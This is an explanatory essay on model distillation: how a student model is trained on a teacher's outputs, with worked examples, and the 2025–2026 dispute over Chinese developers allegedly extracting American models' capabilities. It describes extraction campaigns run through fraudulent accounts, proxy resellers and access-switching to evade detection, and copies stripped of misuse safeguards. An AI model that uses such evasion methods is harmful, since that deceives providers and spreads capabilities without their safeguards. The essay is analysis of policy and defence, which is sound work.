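# Competition and Norms Among AI Developers When Models Can Be Cheaply Copied

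## How an AI model can be copied from its answers

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have long used it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. A company can also distill a rival's model by asking it questions and training on the answers, and so acquire part of an ability that cost the rival far more to produce. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, spend billions of dollars on research, data and computing, and most of them forbid customers to use their models' answers to build a competing model. American developers and government bodies have accused several Chinese companies of doing so anyway. Observers disagree about whether the practice is free-riding that should be stopped or the ordinary way firms learn from one another.

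### How developers build a model

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The probabilities depend on billions of learned numbers called weights. Developers build a model by finding good values for these weights, usually in three stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages in some detail for a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

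Pre-training comes first and uses the most text. The developer runs the text through the model and adjusts the weights so that each actual next token becomes slightly more probable. DeepSeek's base model had 671 billion weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a good assistant and may well respond to a question with more questions.

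In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues the same kind of adjustment on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. People can write those answers, but this is slow and expensive. Another model can also write them, and developers who copy a model's outputs mostly use them this way.

Reinforcement learning dispenses with the example answers. The model makes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. DeepSeek's method drew 16 attempts at each question and, for mathematics, had a program check the final result. It then gave attempt $i$, with score $r_i$, the value

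$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four attempts out of 16 are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Guo and colleagues applied this method to the base model without fine-tuning it first, and its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They trained the finished R1 in four stages, starting with fine-tuning on a few thousand example conversations, followed by reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning, and a second round of reinforcement learning.

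Supervised fine-tuning can use text from any source, but reinforcement learning needs attempts generated by the model being trained, because the signal comes from comparing them. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter essay of February 2026. A rival's model can still help by grading attempts or writing the tasks. The American developer Anthropic described both uses, along with plain training on answers, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

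### What the owner keeps back

Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter the model, so most frontier developers guard them closely. They also keep their training data and methods secret, meaning their choices about what to train on, in what order and for how long. Most now also hide or summarise the reasoning trace, which is the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes out before its final answer. The trace is excellent training material because it contains the working as well as the result.

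Outside software usually accesses a model through an API, a paid interface that accepts a request and returns an answer. The weights stay on the owner's machines. Some APIs have also returned the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens, but a customer usually gets little besides text. That limit determines which kind of distillation an outsider can do.

### Two things called distillation

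*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. It describes how to transfer what a large, slow model has learned to a small one, using the information in the probabilities the large model gives to wrong answers. A picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The small model can learn this from the large model's full list of probabilities, but not from the label "BMW" alone.

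The teacher computes a raw score $v_i$ for each class $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ these are the teacher's ordinary probabilities; a higher value flattens them, which lifts the very small ones to a size that can affect training. The student produces its own probabilities $p_i$ at the same temperature, and training lowers the loss

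$$L = -(1-\alpha)\,T^2\sum_i q_i \log p_i \;-\; \alpha \log p_c^{(T=1)}$$

The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The last term rewards the student for giving the correct class $c$ a high probability at ordinary temperature. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a low weight $\alpha$ on this term. Raising the temperature shrinks the effect of the first term, and the factor $T^2$ offsets this to keep the two terms in balance.

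"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) reports a test of this method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected one setting that made it too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

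A language model also chooses among classes, namely the tokens in its vocabulary, and it does so again at every position in the text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the method over to machine translation. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_{<j}$ for the tokens before position $j$, $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's. Matching the teacher's whole distribution then means lowering

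$$L_{\text{distribution}} = -\sum_{j}\sum_{k} q(k \mid x, y_{<j})\,\log p(k \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $k$ runs over the entire vocabulary. The other kind of distillation needs only a text $\hat y$ that the teacher has written:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{j} \log p(\hat y_j \mid x, \hat y_{<j}), \qquad \hat y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)$$

This formula has no inner sum because, at each position, the student learns only which token the teacher produced. It is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, with the teacher's answer in place of a human's. A copier using an API can normally compute only this version, because the distribution loss requires tens of thousands of probabilities for each token of the answer, and the API does not return them. The distribution loss also requires the two models to share a vocabulary, which models from different companies seldom do.

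Several writers therefore object to the word "distillation". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a research group's essay on competition between developers, calls the current usage inaccurate, and Interconnects prefers "synthetic data". They are right about the word's history, but companies and governments now use it for training on text, and the dispute between developers concerns that practice.

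Each text answer gives the copier less information than the full distribution would, but a copier can make up for part of this by collecting more answers, so a student trained only on text need not be much worse. Averaged over many sampled answers, $L_{\text{text}}$ equals the mismatch between teacher and student over whole answers, and it too is smallest when the two agree. In Kim and Rush's experiments, students trained on the teacher's translations did better than those trained on its word-by-word probabilities from English to German, and about equally well from Thai to English. Those were small translation models, and Kim and Rush used the teacher's highest-scoring translation, whereas an API customer would usually get a sampled one, so the result shows only that training on text can work well. Training on text is also convenient, because the copier has to supply only the questions. *KD4MT*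 (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, reduces the method to two steps, in which the teacher translates a set of source sentences and the student is then trained on the results.

### One answer, followed through

Suppose a copier sends the teacher, the model being copied, this prompt: "A coat costs $80. The shop takes off 25% and then a further 10%. What is the price?" The teacher replies, "25% off 80 leaves 60. 10% off 60 leaves 54. The coat costs $54." The copier stores the prompt and reply together as a training pair.

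Now take a student that tends to get such questions wrong by applying both discounts to the original price. Training runs through the stored reply one token at a time. At the point where the text reads "25% off 80 leaves 60. 10% off", the student might give "80" a probability of 0.60 and the correct "60" only 0.30. The loss at this position is −log 0.30, or about 1.2. The correction to each token's raw score is proportional to the gap between the target and the student's probability, so "60" goes up by 0.70 units and "80" comes down by 0.60. With a step of size one, applied straight to the scores, the student moves as follows (the numbers are invented for illustration):

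| Next token | Student before | Target from the text | Target from the teacher's full distribution | Student after one step on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The loss at that position falls to about 0.53. The fourth column shows what the copier never sees, including that "80" is the teacher's most likely mistake.

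Real training changes the weights, which change the scores, and each step is much smaller than the one in this example. Because the same weights serve every other prompt, a push towards "60" here also slightly changes how the student handles other successive discounts. With enough varied pairs, the student learns the procedure as well as the particular sums. The pair would have taught much less if the reply had been only "$54", which is why copiers want reasoning traces. However, Interconnects reports many cases in which a given teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and it describes choosing and mixing such data as a research problem.

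### With permission and without

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic notes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones for customers. DeepSeek did something similar in public with R1, and there was nobody to object because it owned that model. It used R1's outputs to fine-tune open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) from the Qwen family of the Chinese company Alibaba and the Llama family of the American company Meta. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the Qwen models were fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, and that DeepSeek found its distilled models better than small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning.

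The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief by an industry body of frontier developers, counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher model's owner forbids it, usually in its terms of service. The Forum calls this "adversarial distillation". Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses the term "distillation attack", which it defines partly by the lack of authorisation and partly by secrecy and scale. Both terms imply a judgement that "unauthorised distillation" does not. Authorised and unauthorised distillation use the same loss function, and the training pairs don't show whether the owner agreed.

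Developers can also copy a model unintentionally, because people post chatbot answers on the web and developers collect web pages for pre-training. Guo and colleagues stated that DeepSeek's base model trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, which the base model may have learned from indirectly. They denied deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pre-training. Their denial does not cover later stages of training, where copied answers would be most useful.

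### Other routes to the same ability

Distillation is one of several ways to catch up with a rival. Outsiders can also rebuild a method from published papers and other public information. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Employees who move between rich and poor labs, in either direction, take know-how with them. When a model's weights are open, rivals don't need to imitate it, because anyone can download it once, adapt it and rename it, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) observed. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the complete model without needing to train it.

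These routes are hard to tell apart afterwards. A model may perform like its rival because its developer copied the rival's answers, used the same method or did its own research, and performance alone is not enough to tell which.

### Chronology

- **January 2025.** DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, and OpenAI accused it of having extracted reasoning traces from OpenAI's models.
- **23 February 2026.** Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, all Chinese, of training on its Claude models' outputs through fraudulent accounts; the Frontier Model Forum published its brief on the same day.
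- **April 2026.** American frontier developers took up shared detection of unauthorised distillation, two months after Anthropic had said that it was passing technical indicators to other labs.
- **July 2026.** Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 set off a policy debate in the United States, which Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, described as a year's unresolved argument packed into one news cycle.
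- **September 2026.** Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of systematic extraction in a joint cybersecurity advisory.
- **12 October 2026.** Anthropic announced new defences and put the early reduction in harvested data at 90 to 99 percent.
- **20 November 2026.** Two committees of the US House of Representatives published the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), which attributes much of the apparent progress of Chinese models to capabilities extracted from American ones.

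## The case that copying is free-riding and should be stopped

The accusations of 2025 and 2026 rest on an argument about who pays for research. In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities" of American labs, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported. A free-rider benefits from something others pay for. This may seem unfair, but economists' main worry is that when firms can have something without paying for it, too few may pay for it to get made.

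Anthropic, the White House science office, committees of the House of Representatives and several Washington think tanks make much the same case. Google has been more reserved. It reported a sharp rise in attempts to distil its Gemini models, but it did not limit the charge to China, according to the House Select Committee on China in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (April 2026). Put together from these sources, the argument has six premises:

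1. Frontier research is very expensive.
2. A rival that trains on a model's answers acquires much of its ability in a fraction of the time and for a fraction of the money.
3. With less to recoup, the rival can charge less than the originator.
4. Originators then earn too little from their research, and fewer firms pay for it.
5. Copies may lack the original's safeguards against misuse.
6. Copying gives Chinese developers abilities that the United States has tried to keep from them by restricting exports of chips.

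The economic premises, 1 to 4, could apply to a copier in any country. The security premises, 5 and 6, give a government a reason to act even if it does not care about the companies' profits.

### Why copying might reduce research

*How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026), in The Free Press, says American companies will spend about $700 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and computing power, and describes the spending as a bet that the resulting advances will earn enough to fund the next ones. Much of that equipment will serve customers, so the figure overstates the cost of research. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports, using Epoch AI's data, that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024.

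A copier avoids much of the cost of developing a model. The originator has to find out which methods and data work, and pays for the attempts that fail, whereas the copier pays for the original model's answers and for training on them. The copier can also choose its questions to get the skills it wants most. Some companies pay for permission to copy in this way. The Free Press reports that Apple pays Google for permission to distil Gemini into a better Siri.

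The economic argument against copying applies even when the copy is worse than the original, because many customers will accept a slightly worse model at a much lower price. Holders of this view don't claim that the copy is as good. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in an April 2026 memo that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. He complained that they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks while costing far less, according to ASIS International.

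Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Fable cost $50. Copying may not explain the whole price gap. The House Homeland Security Committee points to state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, which help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, describes copying and state support together as "free-riding backed by industrial policy" and compares them with China's earlier conduct in steel, solar panels and shipbuilding.

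The step from lower prices to less research depends on lead time, the period between a model's release and the arrival of a close imitation. Suppose a model costs $C$ to develop and stays useful for $T$ months. It earns $m$ a month while it has no close rival and a smaller amount $n$ afterwards. With a lead time of $L$ months, the developer recovers its money only if

$$mL + n(T-L) > C$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $3 billion to develop and stays useful for 18 months. It earns $250 million a month alone and $50 million a month once it competes with a copy. If nobody copies it, it earns $4.5 billion. If a copy arrives after six months, it earns $2.1 billion and its developer loses $900 million. A copier that spent $300 million and earned the same $50 million a month for the remaining year would make a profit of $300 million. The original developer needs ten and a half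 months without a copy to break even, and a developer that expects less time than that does better to wait and copy somebody else.

The free-riding argument is that cheap copying reduces the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep, which economists call appropriability, until research is no longer profitable. Even a hostile account, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), accepts that a cheap copy turns a huge investment from an advantage into a burden, but says this is why American companies want their government's protection.

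### Safeguards and military use

Frontier developers try to prevent people from using their models to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep these protections. One plausible reason is that a copier who wants programming ability collects answers about programming, and few of those contain refusals. Kratsios made the stronger charge in his memo that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols. Anthropic adds that if the copier releases the weights, the capabilities spread beyond any government's control.

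The other worry is what the Chinese state will do with the copies. Anthropic expects Chinese labs to feed distilled capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. The Jamestown Foundation reviewed dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and reports that developers are building distilled models for surveillance, public security and cyber operations. According to an early article in Just Security, this danger is the basis for the government's interest, regardless of what the companies lose.

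### How copying bears on chip controls

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China to limit the computing power that Chinese developers can use. Remler and Hayum (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, describe distillation as one way around this limit, alongside smuggled chips, rented foreign hardware and industrial espionage. When a Chinese developer uses an American model to produce training data, American machines generate it, and the developer can use its own scarce chips for something else. Once one Chinese company has improved its model this way, others can distil from that model.

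Anthropic also draws a conclusion about how to interpret Chinese progress. When a company with restricted access to chips releases a model close to the American frontier, observers often infer that clever engineering has overcome the controls. Many drew this inference from Kimi K3 in July 2026. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* described it as an apparent triumph despite the restrictions, and quoted a Chinese blogger who wrote that "this level of quality can't be achieved through distillation".

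Anthropic had rejected that inference five months earlier. The inference holds only if the progress was independent, and in Anthropic's view the progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic also argues that large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips, so the controls would limit both what Chinese developers can train directly and how much they can copy.

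The claim that copying makes up for missing chips is in tension with the claim that copying requires chips. Export controls on chips achieve less if copying makes up for the shortage, but copying can do less of that the more chips it requires. Both claims can be true if copying offsets part of the shortage, but the case for the controls then depends on how large that part is.

K3 shows how hard it is to tell how much a model gained from copying. Kratsios said on X in July that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and argued that distillation is widespread in both China and the United States, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using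 Nvidia's GB300 servers, CyberScoop reported. If he was right on both counts, K3 is poor evidence that engineers can overcome a shortage of chips, and it is unclear how much of its quality came from the copying and how much from the servers.

The House Select Committee makes the strongest claim. It concluded in April that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without Western supply, by which it meant imported chipmaking equipment and memory, American chips rented abroad, and stolen model capabilities.

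### What they want done

Everyone on this side wants better detection, and companies have started by strengthening their own defences. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect suspicious patterns in API traffic. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited most. Fedasiuk places the primary responsibility for defence on the companies. He calls their APIs "embarrassingly porous" and argues that a firm that wants the government to treat its outputs as strategic assets should secure them accordingly.

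When a copier spreads a campaign across several companies, each sees only part of it, so opponents of copying also want intelligence to be shared. Kratsios's memo committed the administration to telling American developers what it knows about the actors and their tactics. Remler and Hayum also want developers and cloud companies to pool what they see. Each company would turn suspicious prompts into hashes (short codes computed from the text) and put them in a common database. Matching hashes would show that two companies were receiving the same prompts, without either disclosing them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* asks the antitrust authorities to confirm that competitors may share such information, because company lawyers are wary of sharing it.

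That article also argues that private defences cannot change a copier's incentives, since the copier gains a great deal and risks very little. Those who want copying stopped therefore call for sanctions. The House Select Committee wants the Commerce Department to consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may supply only under licence. Remler and Hayum propose sanctions in stages. The government would first freeze the assets of proxy resellers, businesses that resell access to a model through accounts that hide the real user, and forbid American companies to provide AI services to the Chinese developers. If the developers carried on, it would freeze their assets too. Just Security prefers letting the president decide whether to impose sanctions to requiring him to, because he can then offer to withhold them in return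 for a change in behaviour.

IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* proposes barring federal agencies from using models whose developers the government has identified as copiers, with exemptions for national security and research. Fedasiuk instead wants the government to require a "nutrition label" that tells customers which base model a service uses and where it processes their data. He also wants public support for American open-weight models, arguing that developers choose Chinese ones because they are free, easy to adapt and cheap to run.

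IAPS criticises Kratsios's memo for leaving out the link between distillation and chips, and asks the Commerce Department to consider distillation when it decides on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The House Select Committee wants to require licences for rented chips too. It would treat remote access to a controlled chip, or to a model's capabilities, as equivalent to an export.

### Whether the wrong is the training or the deceit

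Those who make this case object only to unauthorised distillation, and SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* calls authorisation "the key distinction". But a developer can lack authorisation without deceiving anyone. For example, a company could open an account in its own name, pay the full price, and train a competing model on the answers even though the terms of service forbid it.

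Fedasiuk would not sanction that company. He thinks breaching a user agreement is usually a civil matter, and wants the government to punish fabricated identities and systems built to evade security controls. He argues that a ban on distillation itself would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three large labs to the detriment of everyone else. The House Select Committee's proposed definition of adversarial distillation does cover the company, because breaching terms that prohibit training a competitor is enough, even without fraud. Remler and Hayum count the evasion of contractual controls as unauthorised access, but their definition would cover the company only if the extraction was large-scale and done for a foreign adversary or for developers under that adversary's jurisdiction.

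The economic premises support the committee's broader rule. An honest customer who copies saves as much research as a dishonest one and can undercut the originator by as much. Fedasiuk's rule doesn't stop this free-riding, but it lets a government punish fraud without deciding how much imitation a market should allow.

Fedasiuk and the House Select Committee also differ widely on how much copying explains Chinese progress. Fedasiuk attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expects an end to distillation attacks to "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. He also wants an independent body to verify an attack before the government imposes sanctions, because the evidence has so far come from the accusers' own investigations. Remler and Hayum reply, in effect, that policymakers cannot wait for complete information.

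### Which premises evidence can test

All six premises are factual claims. Researchers can estimate what frontier research costs, and how much ability a developer gains and how much money it saves by training on a rival's answers, although the early Just Security article concedes that outsiders will find it hard to measure the gain from any particular campaign. They can study whether those savings explain the low prices, and whether developers cut research when imitations arrive sooner. They can test whether copies refuse dangerous requests as often as the originals do. Measuring how far copied answers compensate for missing chips requires information about Chinese developers' training that few outsiders have.

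These premises alone don't show that governments should prevent copying. The lost research and added danger must also outweigh what customers gain from cheaper models, and the remedies must do less harm than the copying. Evidence can inform both judgements, but it cannot settle how much an American lead is worth, or whether a customer who has deceived nobody does wrong by training on answers it paid for.

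## The case that learning from rivals' models is ordinary competition

Many people who build AI models think a customer who learns from a rival's model does nothing wrong. Firms routinely study their competitors' products and then make something cheaper or better, and on this view a model's answers are one more thing to study.

Defenders of copying make four independent arguments. They say that nearly everyone trains on other models' outputs, that frontier developers did the same to writers and artists, that the accusations against Chinese companies lack evidence, and that nobody can stop copying without unacceptable downsides. The comparison with writers and artists is a matter of principle. The other arguments depend mostly on facts, although copying could be common and still be unfair.

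### A standard method

In *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, May 2026), Nathan Lambert calls distillation an industry standard. Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, thinks most start-ups and smaller research groups have very likely distilled a Claude, GPT or Gemini model in some way. Larger companies do it too. Elon Musk eventually answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as widely used in training that year's frontier models, though this includes models learning from their own outputs, a practice nobody objects to.

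It can also be hard to say which models count as distilled. Lambert gives the example of a developer who uses a GPT model to write training examples for a small model that turns PDF files into clean text. The developer then runs the small model over a large collection of documents and trains a new model from scratch on the results. Lawmakers writing a ban on distillation would have to decide whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT, and the developer's lawyers would need to know too.

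Frontier developers have seldom enforced their ban on training competing models. Lambert knows of only one prominent case before the recent Chinese ones in which a developer restricted a company's account. Small builders have therefore worked in a grey area for years. Lambert doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright. He fears vaguer rules that would expose American companies to legal risk for using a model whose developer may have distilled another, or that would demand paperwork small projects can't manage. He estimates that if nearly all the Chinese open-weight models disappeared from American use, replacements would take at least six months to build and win users. By then, many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other subjects. The Chinese companies would probably keep distilling.

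Much of the American industry shares some of this worry. In July 2026 many companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that asks policymakers not to "conflate legitimate model-development techniques with misappropriation". OpenAI and Google signed it, though both have complained of unauthorised distillation. Signing was consistent with those complaints, because the letter also says that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raise legitimate concerns. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it also opposed a blanket ban on open models and preferred controls based on capability and the risk of misuse, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*.

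Nearly 200 American start-ups separately asked the Trump administration not to block Chinese open-weight models, warning that a ban would kill hundreds of companies, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. China's government has since cited their plea in its own defence. The plea is evidence of the harm a ban might do, but the start-ups were defending their access to cheap models, and a company can want Kimi K3 without having a view on how Moonshot trained it. The government had not imposed a ban by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that it had neither put the accused developers on the Entity List nor issued a comprehensive policy on distillation.

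Opponents of copying, such as IAPS, reply that they object only to extracting a model's capabilities in violation of the provider's terms. But that objection still applies to honest builders who openly train a competing model.

Lambert would judge copying by how the copier got access to the model. He wants developers to be able to offer their APIs without exposing what they meant to keep private, and he would call the use of jailbreaks, hacking or false identities "abuse" rather than "distillation". Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, also wants policy to target fraudulent access without creating new property rights in model outputs. Fedasiuk takes nearly the same position. The argument from common practice is therefore a good objection to a broad rule such as the House Select Committee's, but not to a rule against fraud.

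### The charge of a double standard

Frontier developers trained their models on books, articles and web pages, mostly without asking the writers. Many readers remembered this when Anthropic made its accusations in February 2026. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a Reddit user's "How the turn tables" and notes that five months earlier Anthropic had settled a lawsuit with authors for $1.5 billion. The authors had accused it of downloading books in bulk from unlicensed online collections known as shadow libraries. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026), a post on an intellectual property blog, suggests that a company complaining of cheap copies should remember what creators had been saying about AI developers.

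The American government faces the same charge. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, arguing that training on copyrighted text is fair use, an exception that permits some copying without a licence. About a week later, three security agencies accused Chinese companies of systematically extracting American models' capabilities. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) argues that the government cannot consistently hold both positions.

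A distiller could use part of the brief, which The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reproduces. The department warned that if developers had to pay for licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them, giving those companies an "oligopoly on LLM training". A small developer could similarly argue that if it may not learn from a frontier model's outputs, it has to rediscover what the frontier developer found out, which perhaps only the largest companies can afford to do.

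The frontier developers have a serious reply, which is that an API customer has accepted a contract, while someone who reads a published article has usually promised the writer nothing about how they will use what they learn. The customers Anthropic complains of allegedly used thousands of false accounts to get around both the contract and a ban on serving China. One can consistently think that training on published text is fair use and that lying to gain access to a private service is wrong.

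This reply explains why the lying is wrong, but not whether an honest customer who trains on the answers does any wrong beyond breaking a contract. It also assumes that frontier developers got their own data cleanly, which was disputed in the authors' lawsuit and in a separate case over Anthropic's scraping of Reddit. And it gives great weight to who can impose a contract. A company that keeps its model behind a login can make every user agree to conditions, but a novelist has no practical way to make readers promise not to train a model on a book. Jenkins adds that if a company like Anthropic has significant market power, restrictions on access to its services deserve scrutiny because they may hold back competition.

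Sokhansanj argues that frontier developers learned from open-source software, published research and their users' data, and that also giving them broad rights to stop others learning from their models would further concentrate AI capabilities and economic power. This argument doesn't depend on showing that any developer is hypocritical.

The demand for consistency cannot settle whether copying is acceptable, because there are two ways to be consistent. One is to permit learning both from other people's work and from rivals' models. Ben Thompson takes this position in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, which proposes a law that would make collecting training data fair use and bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. Willison (2026), who quotes the proposal, likes that it answers the hypocrisy. But an author who thinks that AI developers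 should pay for books and that distillers should pay for answers is just as consistent. The charge of hypocrisy only rules out claiming a freedom to learn from other people's work while denying it to others. Evidence about incentives might help to choose between the two consistent positions.

### The Chinese government's answer

In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lacked evidence or legal backing. It credited Chinese progress to years of basic research and said Chinese models appear very soon after American ones and in some cases lead the world. It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

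CSET, which translated the statement, says that the ministry flatly denies that Chinese companies distilled American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. A company can consistently deny distilling a model and argue that doing so would have been acceptable. But if distillation is normal and legitimate, a company has less reason to deny it, unless it breached a contract by doing it.

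The ministry's next statement relied more on the second defence. It responded to the September accusations that the distillation was "aggressive, malicious and targeted" and that the Chinese government was aware of it, according to China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations* (2026). The ministry again called the accusations groundless. But according to *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, it devoted much of its reply to defending distillation as "a common practice for mutual learning" and complained that the United States had smeared common practices as aggressive acts. It promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

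The factual denial is strongest against the specific charge that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denies this, and an article in Just Security quotes Lambert's judgement that, given the dates, Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". This leaves open whether Moonshot learned from older American models. A general denial is much harder to believe. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using American models' output to train domestic rivals in increasingly sophisticated ways.

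The countercharge that American companies distil Chinese models is true, but most of those models have open weights. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that a Western developer can legally learn from a Chinese open model, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their own models. The American examples therefore show that distillation is useful and widespread, but they are weak evidence that it is acceptable without permission. Musk's admission about xAI is a better precedent for the ministry, since OpenAI's models are closed and its terms forbid such use.

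### Living with copying

A final, practical argument is that a developer can't sell useful answers without also supplying possible training data. Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects in February 2026 that fully restricting distillation "seems almost impossible" and would be far harder than restricting chip shipments. A developer that considers its model's capabilities too valuable to risk can withdraw the API and offer the model only inside its own products. Lambert expects no leading developer to do that soon, because the API is too important to the business.

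Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected and visited most of China's leading AI developers in 2026, doubts that stopping distillation would achieve much. He describes distillation as a shortcut to data, which independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax badly need. Developers inside large companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, can draw on data from the parent's other businesses. China also lacks firms like those that American developers pay for expert training data, but Xu thinks it could build that industry fairly easily if there were demand. On this account, a complete stop to distillation would set some Chinese developers back for a while and then push them to fix their weakness in data. Xu defends Anthropic's right to refuse customers, but suggests that an American who wants China to stay behind might do better to let some distillation continue, since a developer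 that depends on a teacher model may never learn how to overtake it. He is not sure of this, and observes that hard-working students do end up surpassing their teachers.

News from November 2026 suggests that "impossible" may be too strong. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with new American rules on overseas data centres, were delaying models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, though it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the blocks. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more, but only if it loses all access to computing abroad.

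Developers who can't prevent copying can still try to stay ahead of it. Thompson's advice, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Words of wisdom on Chinese AI and our responses* (2026), is to "let the frontier labs win by being better". Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* says the labs should earn their high prices through capability, product and distribution rather than scarcity. Foundation Capital is a venture capital firm, and cheaper models would help the start-ups it backs.

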